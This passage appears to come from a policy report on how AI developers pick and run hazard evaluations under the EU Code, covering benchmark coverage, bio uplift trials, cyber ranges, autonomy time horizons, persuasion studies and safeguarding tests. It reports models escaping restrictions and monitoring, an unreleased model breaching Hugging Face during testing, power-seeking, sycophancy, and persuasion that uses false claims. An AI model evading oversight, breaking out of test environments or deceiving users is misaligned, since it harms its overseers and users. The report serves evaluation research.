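| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Tracked | Listed | Includes hacking |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Self-improvement tracked; other forms under research | Listed; most risk levels exploratory | Included |
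| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Not tracked | Listed; no risk levels yet | Included |
| Discrimination | Example to consider | Not listed | Not listed | Includes stereotyping and group hatred |
| Mental health | Example to consider | Not listed | Not listed | Includes self-harm and distress |
| Child safety | Example to consider | Not listed | Not listed | Included |
| Privacy | Example to consider | Not listed | Not listed | Included |
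| Concentration of power | Example to consider | Not listed | Not listed | Includes power-seeking by models |

A developer may still test for a hazard that its framework leaves out. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below the framework's bar for severity, and Google DeepMind tested Gemini for threats to child safety and privacy. A framework matters because it ties test results to decisions. If a model reaches OpenAI's "high" level for cyberattacks, the company has promised not to release it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's framework contains no equivalent promise for a model that does badly on a test of discrimination or mental health.

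### What public benchmarks cover

A long list of hazards is of little use if the available tests don't cover them. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) investigated how well popular benchmarks match the capabilities and propensities in the EU Code. They chose five benchmarks that seemed relevant to the Code from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in their public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. More than half came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and 30% from the bias benchmark BBQ.

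There were too many questions to classify by hand, so the researchers labelled a sample of 597, marking every capability and propensity that each question tested. They then had three language models label the same sample and chose the one whose labels best matched their own, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Gemini then classified the full set, and could put a question in more than one category.

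The questions covered the hazards very unevenly. Gemini found 104,640 questions that tested a tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as fact. It found 56,249 on discriminatory bias, 96% of them from BBQ, and 36,258 on unreliable performance. But only 31 questions tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested CBRN capabilities and 5 tested the ability to act autonomously. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research, or whether it would collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

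The large question counts overstate how well the benchmarks test these hazards. MMLU accounted for most of the hallucination questions because the classification treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although the model might not know the answer. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intentions tested knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could do well on them without behaving ethically.

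Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four compulsory hazards. They counted hallucination and bias towards harmful manipulation, for example, because false or prejudiced statements could contribute to it. This makes a big difference to the totals:

| Compulsory hazard | Questions directly on the hazard | Total with related categories | Total as a share of all questions |
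|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 642 | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN | 17 | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 31 | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research | 844 | 0.4% |

The 88.2% figure is misleading because questions that directly test a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive make up only 0.3% of the set. The researchers also got their totals by adding up the categories, so a question in two categories counted twice. A developer that reported "88% coverage" of manipulation on this basis would have shown very little about whether its model could manipulate anyone.

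Gemini's labels are another source of error. It classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. That looks like a mistake, because a difficult academic question mainly tests knowledge and reasoning. Those labels make up more than half of the CBRN total. The check against human labels is also weak evidence about the rarest categories. If only 17 questions in 194,955 concern CBRN capabilities, a random sample of 597 would probably contain none of them. The small counts are therefore uncertain, though exam questions and bias tests are unlikely to include many tests of self-replication.

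The study's main limitation is that it covers only six public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential tests. Their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic reported results from a SecureBio benchmark, but they didn't include it among the six. They also left out one capability in the Code, the ability to cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights, so the study can't show how well benchmarks cover it. Newer public tests have begun to fill some gaps. DualChem, for instance, has 600 chemistry questions, about 35 times the number of CBRN questions in the whole study. The results show that a long table of scores on popular benchmarks is poor evidence that developers have tested for weapons or loss of control, but they don't show that developers fail to do so.

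### Rare catastrophes and everyday harms

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to make clear that the chapter's duties concern only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They think this follows from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and worried that the Act's computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier.

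One practical reason for this position is that other laws already deal with discrimination and privacy, whereas few dealt with AI-assisted pandemics before the recent AI laws. Another is that developers can learn about common harms from complaints and incident reports after release, but they can't wait for evidence of a catastrophe. OpenAI also says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

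Supporters of broader assessment can reply that a narrow focus misses some large harms. OpenAI's second framework counts deaths "arising from a single incident". A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations would not reach the figure of 50 deaths in one incident, although more people would have died. Counting deaths and dollars also misses violations of rights. A biased model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants might kill nobody and cause losses that are hard to add up. An ordinary fault in a widely used model can also affect a very large number of people before complaints lead to a correction.

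People can disagree about which of two hazards is more important to test for even when the expected harm is the same. A hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people has the same expected death toll, 100, as one that is certain to kill 100. Many people would consider the first worse because society might not recover from it. Others would give priority to the second because its deaths are certain, while the 1 in 10,000 estimate might be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

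Testing for everyday harms takes less time away from studying severe hazards than it might seem. A developer can check for many everyday harms with cheap question sets, while a serious study of weapons or loss of control needs scarce specialists. Dropping the tests for bias would free up very little of what is needed to study how much a model helps people build weapons. The stronger argument for testing fewer hazards is that regulators have few staff and would have to read all the results.

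Developers also seem to focus their safety work on hazards that are already on the lists. When Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, nearly all did well on basic content safety and on risks in particular industries, but markedly worse on autonomy, scientific misuse, manipulation and catastrophic risks. The researchers suggest that developers have had longer to train their models against the basic hazards because those were defined first. Harder questions in the newer categories may also explain some of the gap. But if the researchers' explanation is right, a hazard left off the lists is likely to get less safety work as well as less testing.

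### Choosing on a limited budget

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises published advice from INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation, on what to do when time, computing power and expertise are short. INESIA advises evaluators to ask first what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. They should then start with light tests and investigate further where these give a signal.

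The first piece of advice can rule out an impressive but useless test. Suppose a developer has already decided to give its model the strongest available safeguards against biological misuse, because it can't be sure the model wouldn't help a novice. An expensive uplift study might be informative, but it won't affect the release if the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the study found. The money would be better spent on checking whether the safeguards work, or on testing for a hazard about which the developer is still undecided.

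Quick checks let a small team cover many more hazards. Suppose the team has 100 working days, a thorough study of one hazard takes 40 days, and a quick check takes two. The team could spend 80 days studying two hazards thoroughly and leave the rest untested. Or it could use the same 80 days to check 20 hazards quickly and study one thoroughly. The second plan is usually better if the team doesn't know in advance where the problems are. But the team won't look again at a hazard that a quick check wrongly clears, so the checks should err towards false alarms rather than missed problems.

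The Code similarly lets developers run lighter tests during development, and their full assessment before release needn't repeat earlier work that still applies. They can also do less for a model that is no more capable than one they have already assessed and found acceptable, provided no new scenario for harm has appeared. This leaves more effort for new hazards, but any mistake in the original assessment carries over to the later model.

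### Hazards that arise in combination

Some hazards appear only when several factors combine. A model that is good at finding security flaws might always stop when told to, and one that ignores instructions might be bad at hacking. A model that is good at hacking and also ignores instructions could break out of its developer's test environment. If separate teams test hacking and obedience, each may report a result that looks tolerable on its own.

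OpenAI anticipated this combination in its framework, warning that a model with strong cyber capabilities that could also act on its own for long periods might get past the company's restrictions and monitoring. That would undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI tracked cyber capabilities at every covered release but treated long-range autonomy as a subject for further research. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This was one of several incidents in which leading developers' models got past safeguards during testing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes growing evidence that such models can plan and carry out attacks in pursuit of broader goals, particularly when testers lower the models' safeguards.

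Developers cannot test every combination of the Code's 37 possible sources of risk, which make 666 pairs and 7,770 groups of three. Scenarios help because each describes one complete route to a harm, with all the capabilities, propensities and circumstances it would need. The developer can test that combination, for example by giving a model a difficult task, real tools and an opportunity to break a rule. However, this method only covers scenarios that somebody has thought of.

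### Looking for hazards nobody listed

In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a long list of things that can go wrong with general-purpose models, designed for use as a checklist. They warn that neither the list nor anything derived from it is exhaustive. They explain that safety engineers assume people will overlook things, which is why engineers combine checklists with other methods, such as hiring specialists who can relate a new situation to past incidents.

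Signatories to the Code must also carry out "open-ended testing", which means looking for unexpected behaviour or abilities in a model without using a fixed set of questions. A tester might give the model a week of varied office work and read everything it did, including the parts nobody had planned to score. Testers from different professions, such as nursing, teaching and fraud investigation, would notice different problems. The Code also suggests interviews and community consultations, which could bring in people who might be affected by the model but would never apply to be testers.

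A requirement for open-ended testing is especially easy to meet on paper. Two employees could chat with a model for an afternoon, notice nothing strange and record that they had done it. A useful record would show how long the testers spent, what expertise they had, what they tried, and whether their findings led to any new tests.

Developers can roughly estimate how many problems they have missed by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams search the same model independently. One finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably found about half of all the problems, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving roughly four. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that every problem is equally easy to find, and both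 teams are likely to miss the same obscure ones. If the two lists hardly overlap, the developer has good reason to keep looking.

The experts who drafted the safety chapter saw a similar gap among regulators. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's overstretched AI Office to follow frontier AI developments and work out what they meant for the office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit for this work.

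## What the tests for each hazard measure

A developer needs a test for each hazard on its list. Testers can't let a model help cause a real harm like an epidemic, so they measure something that stands in for it, such as written answers about viruses, a break-in to a mock company network or a change in somebody's opinion. They then have to infer from the result what might happen in the world, which takes many more steps for some hazards than for others.

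### Biology and chemistry

Most biological testing starts with written questions about laboratory work. Testers mark the model's answers and compare its score with that of human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench are two well-known question sets, and leading models now beat experts on tests of this kind. DualChem is a similar set for chemistry.

A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but an attacker would also have to get it out of the model and use it. Experts usually write the test questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't know. A novice may also not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next, and some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text.

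Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much these obstacles matter. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people from the Boston area, nearly all with little or no laboratory experience, eight weeks in a real laboratory. Everyone could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks involved a type of virus that doesn't cause disease and is used in gene therapy. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

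The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seem to have made no difference, but nine successes are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

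Their other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model's help makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial produced few successes, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

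Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Among the people with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. The models also frequently got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Exam scores and laboratory results may differ because question sets overstate how useful a model is to an untrained person, or because the trial understates what a more practised user could get out of the same model. Hong and colleagues think both may be true.

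Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so a real project would have been harder. But the models were from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer mistakes. The trial also doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

This trial is of little use for assessing the risks from toxic chemicals. OpenAI treats biological results as an indicator for both biological and chemical weapons, but success at growing cells is poor evidence about whether somebody could make and handle a dangerous chemical. Public tests for chemical weapons still consist mainly of written questions.

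### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to test for because testers can build a computer network for a model to attack without hurting anyone. The simplest test is a "capture-the-flag" challenge. The tester gives the model a small system with a weakness, and the model succeeds if it exploits the weakness and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag. Before April 2025, no model could complete the British AI Security Institute's expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

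Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. The testers count how many steps it completes, which lets them compare models that never reach the end. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model averaged 16.

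| Results reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| July–August | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
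| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth was cut short) |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The May results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* show that a model's score can go out of date while its name stays the same. Anthropic had given the institute a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed twice as many runs of The Last Ones as the April version. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that by the summer the most capable American models were completing six or seven runs in ten, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed only one in ten. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.

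The Last Ones is an easy target because nobody defends the network, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately built in a route for the attack. AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Zero Energy, which the institute spent five months building, is much harder, with stronger defences and no planted route. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models then solved it in every run they finished, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its earlier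 ranges. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). This is a reasonable claim about what the models can do, since a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve their performance. But it doesn't follow that a real company would be as easy to break into. The testers used models without their usual safeguards and turned off one of the network's protections for technical reasons. The network had automatic defences, but no security team was watching it. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The simulated company kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud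 services.

Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

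Once a model solves Zero Energy every time, the test in its present form can measure further improvement only in speed and cost. Some other tests can still show whether models are solving more problems. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, sets models challenges on real systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

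The biology trial measured people working with a model, while the cyber ranges measure a model working alone. AISI did not test how much either Astra model could help a human attacker. A developer therefore can't tell from the range results whether its model would turn an amateur into a competent hacker, although an amateur has less to do if the model can carry out the whole attack unaided.

### Autonomy and AI research

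A model that can work for a long time without help could do more damage with any of its other abilities. One that could carry out AI research might speed up the development of more capable models. Testers study both possibilities partly by measuring the length of the tasks a model can finish.

Testers collect tasks, find out how long each one takes a skilled person, and have the model try them all. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so the testers estimate the task length at which the model still succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter standard. This length is the model's "time horizon". It is measured in the time a person would take, so a model with a two-hour time horizon may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

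METR, the non-profit evaluator, measures time horizons on software tasks, and AISI does the same for cyber tasks. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and METR's results imply about 4.2 months for software. A horizon of 16 minutes grows to about 45 minutes after a year if it doubles every eight months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months.

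AISI's tasks are now nearly too easy to measure the newest models. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. In May 2026 Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could no longer tell at what task length the model would begin to fail. AISI could calculate a horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

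A time horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test, which are self-contained and have a clear measure of success. An employee's work also involves vague instructions, colleagues who change their minds and mistakes that nobody notices for a month. A model that completes a 12-hour test task may therefore fail at a shorter task with these complications.

To test how well models can do AI research, developers also give them tasks from their own work, such as finding out why a training run failed, making a program run faster or reproducing another team's experiment. They then compare the results with what their own researchers achieved. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as one of its three main hazards, so these results can affect its release decisions. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, because the tasks often depend on confidential code.

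Success on research tasks also doesn't directly show how much a model would speed up research. Suppose a model does a share *p* of a laboratory's work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The work as a whole then goes 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as fast. A model that takes over half the work doubles the pace, and one that takes over 80% makes it five times as fast. To use this formula, a developer has to know what share of its research the test tasks represent. The developer probably doesn't know this, because tasks with a clear right answer are the easiest to turn into tests, and some research work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, has no clear right answer.

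Neither kind of test shows whether a model would use its autonomy against its instructions. That depends on the model's propensities, which need separate tests.

### Manipulation

Researchers test whether a model can change people's minds by measuring people's views before and after they talk to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this with 6,923 people in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with either a model or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by giving information. Other participants chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics, which showed how far ratings drift when nobody tries to change them.

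Among the human persuaders, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from an online persuasion tournament by 7.2. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition managed 8.3, after choosing the topics themselves and spending about eight paid hours on research. The models beat every group, by 4.6 to 8.2 points. After practising against the model that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

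The models' lead seems to come from the amount of information they can supply. They replied almost instantly, and their messages were about five times as long as a debater's. When the researchers made a model write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner had given them inaccurate information.

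People can change their survey answers without changing what they do, so the researchers also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the model by about 21p.

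Both effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could not detect any greater generosity among people who had talked to the model than among the others.

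The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes. The experiments don't test whether a propagandist could get people's attention in the first place, and most people would probably scroll past. They also don't cover a chatbot that somebody confides in every evening, which would have far more than 14 minutes and might also have their trust.

They also measure persuasion, which is broader than the strategic distortion that the EU Code calls manipulation. A model that persuades someone with accurate facts about a children's charity has not distorted anything. But the finding about false claims suggests that a dishonest operator would lose little by using them.

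These experiments weaken OpenAI's case for monitoring manipulation after release rather than testing for it beforehand, at least for one-to-one conversation. A developer could use a smaller version of the same design to compare a new model with its predecessor in such conversations before launch.

### Everyday harms

Written questions work better for testing some everyday harms than for testing weapons risks, because a bad answer can harm the user directly. If a test question asks about a drug and the model gives a dangerous dose, the test has captured most of what could go wrong.

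Tests of bias are often more indirect. A question in BBQ might describe a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and ask which of them was struggling with the technology. The story doesn't reveal the answer, so a model should say it can't tell. Testers count how often it instead picks the person who fits the stereotype, in this case the grandfather. A good score is evidence that a model avoids stereotypes when the question makes them easy to spot, but it doesn't show how the model would rank 500 real job applications.

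*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of a benchmark that tests for many everyday harms, including hate, suicide and self-harm, and child sexual exploitation. Testers send the model a large set of prompts, and other, specialised models flag replies that break the rules. The tested model gets one of five grades, the lowest being "poor", for each hazard and overall.

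Several leading models received "good" or "very good" in normal use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Every model in the report did worse on prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The grades are relative. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, "good" means that a model seems no riskier, within the scope of the test, than a reference group of models already available. If that whole group were bad at recognising a distressed user, an equally bad model could still get a good grade. The public French results also leave out models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because the companies had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results.

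Child safety is particularly hard to test. In many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children for any purpose, so evaluators there can't test an image model by asking it to make them. Checking whether a model refuses written requests is easier, but it only indirectly measures what the model could produce. Refusals also don't show how a model would treat a child who has been talking to it for weeks.

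Many other harms can build up in the same way, and a single-question test will miss them. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, describes how a model can gradually become too reassuring or take on the role of a doctor without ever giving one obviously bad reply. The study tests for this with simulated patients over many exchanges, in English and Chinese. Factual accuracy can erode too. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) shows that models become more likely to abandon their first answer as a user keeps suggesting alternatives. A patient convinced of the wrong diagnosis may eventually get a model to agree, even though it would have correctly answered a medical exam question on the subject.

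Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, measured this gap directly. With three experienced mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks a model for everyday help, such as what to cook for dinner, while showing signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario contains five signs, none alarming on its own. In one version, the user mentions all five in a single message at the 21st turn. In the other, the user mentions them in passing throughout the conversation. The support workers decided in advance what a good reply would be, from gently suggesting support to pausing the task and addressing the problem.

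The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. Four of them (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) gave a good enough reply 26% to 59% of the time when the signs appeared together, but only 3% to 6% of the time when the signs were spread out. The other two, both Claude models, did much better, at 68% to 97% with the signs together and 59% to 87% with them spread out. Claude Opus 5, the best of the six, still failed to give a good enough reply in 13% of the conversations where the signs were spread out.

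Every model received the same words from the user, so differences in user wording can't explain the result. The four weaker models had the same information in both versions but usually failed to act on it when it arrived gradually. A developer that used only the single-message version could have reported a success rate of up to 59% for a model that managed at most 6% in the gradual version. The Claude models' results show that the gap isn't inevitable.

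A drawback of fixed messages is that they don't change in response to the model's replies, as a real user's would. Somebody might say more after a kind question, or stop mentioning their troubles after a careless answer. Developers also need to include conversations in which nothing is wrong, because otherwise a model that told every tired student to see a doctor would pass.

Peart and colleagues list developers' own claims of progress, including OpenAI's report that GPT-5 raised compliance with the company's rules on delusion, psychosis and mania from 27% to 93% in internal tests. Those figures and the new ones come from different models and tests, so they don't contradict each other. But interpreting the 93% figure requires knowing whether the users in OpenAI's test had stated their problems openly.

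### Which tests come closest to real harm

| Hazard | What testers usually score | Closest test to a real outcome | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Answers to expert questions | Novices' success in a laboratory | Trial too small, and its models are old |
| Chemical weapons | Answers to expert questions | No comparable trial among the tests described here | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
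| Cyberattacks | Challenges solved, steps completed | Control of a well-defended mock network | Human defenders |
| Autonomy and AI research | Length of task completed | Research tasks from a developer's own work | Messy work with no clear right answer |
| Manipulation | Change in opinion | Real donations | Months of contact, and campaigns at scale |
| Bias and false information | Answers to questions | The answers themselves | Decisions that people base on the answers |
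| Mental health | Replies to single messages | Replies in long scripted conversations | What happens to the user |
| Child safety | Refusals | Refusals | Long contact with real children |

Manipulation and cyberattacks have the most direct tests, largely because researchers can safely stage something close to the harmful outcome. In these tests, a person actually gives away money or a model takes over a working network, though one that belongs to no real organization. Both outcomes also occur within hours. Once AISI had built Zero Energy, each further attempt cost a few hundred dollars.

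The biological trial also measured a real outcome, but participants spent around 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the results came out six months after the work had finished. No developer could repeat that for every release. A developer could instead use an occasional trial to interpret its quicker tests, by giving its question sets to the models from the trial and recording how much practical help went with each score. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that in 2025, models that outscored experts on written tests gave novices only modest help. This comparison becomes less useful as new models differ more from those in the trial, so somebody has to keep running new trials.

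Tests for AI research and chemical weapons are weaker proxies for harm. Testers can measure how well a model does part of the work, but they have little evidence connecting that performance to the harm. Tests for bias and false information are better proxies because the model's answers often cause the harm directly. A developer can also check large numbers of these answers cheaply.

There are hardly any agreed tests for loss of control or for the harms of long relationships with a chatbot. For mental health, experts don't even agree on what a model should say. Peart and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from models and agreed poorly, because some put the patient's immediate safety first and others gave more weight to keeping the patient engaged or to cultural context. Without a common standard, a developer can choose one that its model already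 meets.

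## What a score shows and what a clean result leaves open

Suppose the developer worried about toxic chemicals finds that its model answered 40% of a set of chemistry questions correctly and refused all 300 requests for help with a weapon. Both results are less reassuring than they seem, because the model might have scored 80% with a better prompt, and it might still comply with one weapons request in every 200.

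In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, which gives advice on automated tests. It notes that the EU Code requires developers to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The network also tells evaluators to check that a test measures what its makers say it measures, which is called construct validity.

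A driving test illustrates these terms. A written exam on road signs lacks construct validity as a test of steering, because it measures knowledge of the signs. A drive round an empty track measures steering but has little external validity if the learner will drive in rush-hour traffic. If a second examiner would have given the same drive a different mark, the result isn't reproducible. Internal validity means that no fault in the test itself, such as a car with bad brakes, explains the result.

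### Whether a test measures what its makers claim

Many benchmarks come with little evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any such evidence. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

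Reusing human exams can cause problems that are hard to notice. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score therefore wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, tests reading comprehension as well as reasoning. Models also did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had got into their training data, which researchers call contamination.

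These faults can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a special format, which is difficult for some models. If a model gives correct instructions for making a toxic chemical but puts them in the wrong field, it gets no marks, and its score understates the danger. Contamination raises scores instead, which can hide a real problem on a test of good behaviour. On a test of dangerous knowledge, it can make a model look more capable than it is, which may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

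Evaluators can measure the extra skills separately, for example by checking whether the model can use the answer format when the questions are easy. They can also keep the questions secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both pictures and text.

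The percentages in the review are rough, because when two experts independently reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers published up to 2024, so it leaves out companies' internal tests and most government ones, which may be better or worse.

### How answer format and software change a safety score

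Testers usually send questions straight to the model, but companies often wrap the model in other software, called a scaffold, which can break a task into steps, call tools or have several copies of the model work together. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether this changes the results by running six leading models on four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the tests produced 60,112 scored answers.

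Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, "map-reduce", lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more bad answer in every 14 questions. It splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the replies. When it split multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered them as open questions. Much of the apparent loss of safety may therefore have come from the change in question format.

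Gringras then compared the two formats directly in a separate experiment with five models. Without the answer options, scores rose by 4.8 points on the bias questions and 19.6 points on sycophancy, but fell by 9.2 points on MMLU, the general knowledge exam. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from the scoring, so the results don't prove that models are less biased in open conversation.

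An average can also hide opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore has to test the model together with the scaffold people will use, rather than test the model alone and subtract a standard amount for the scaffold.

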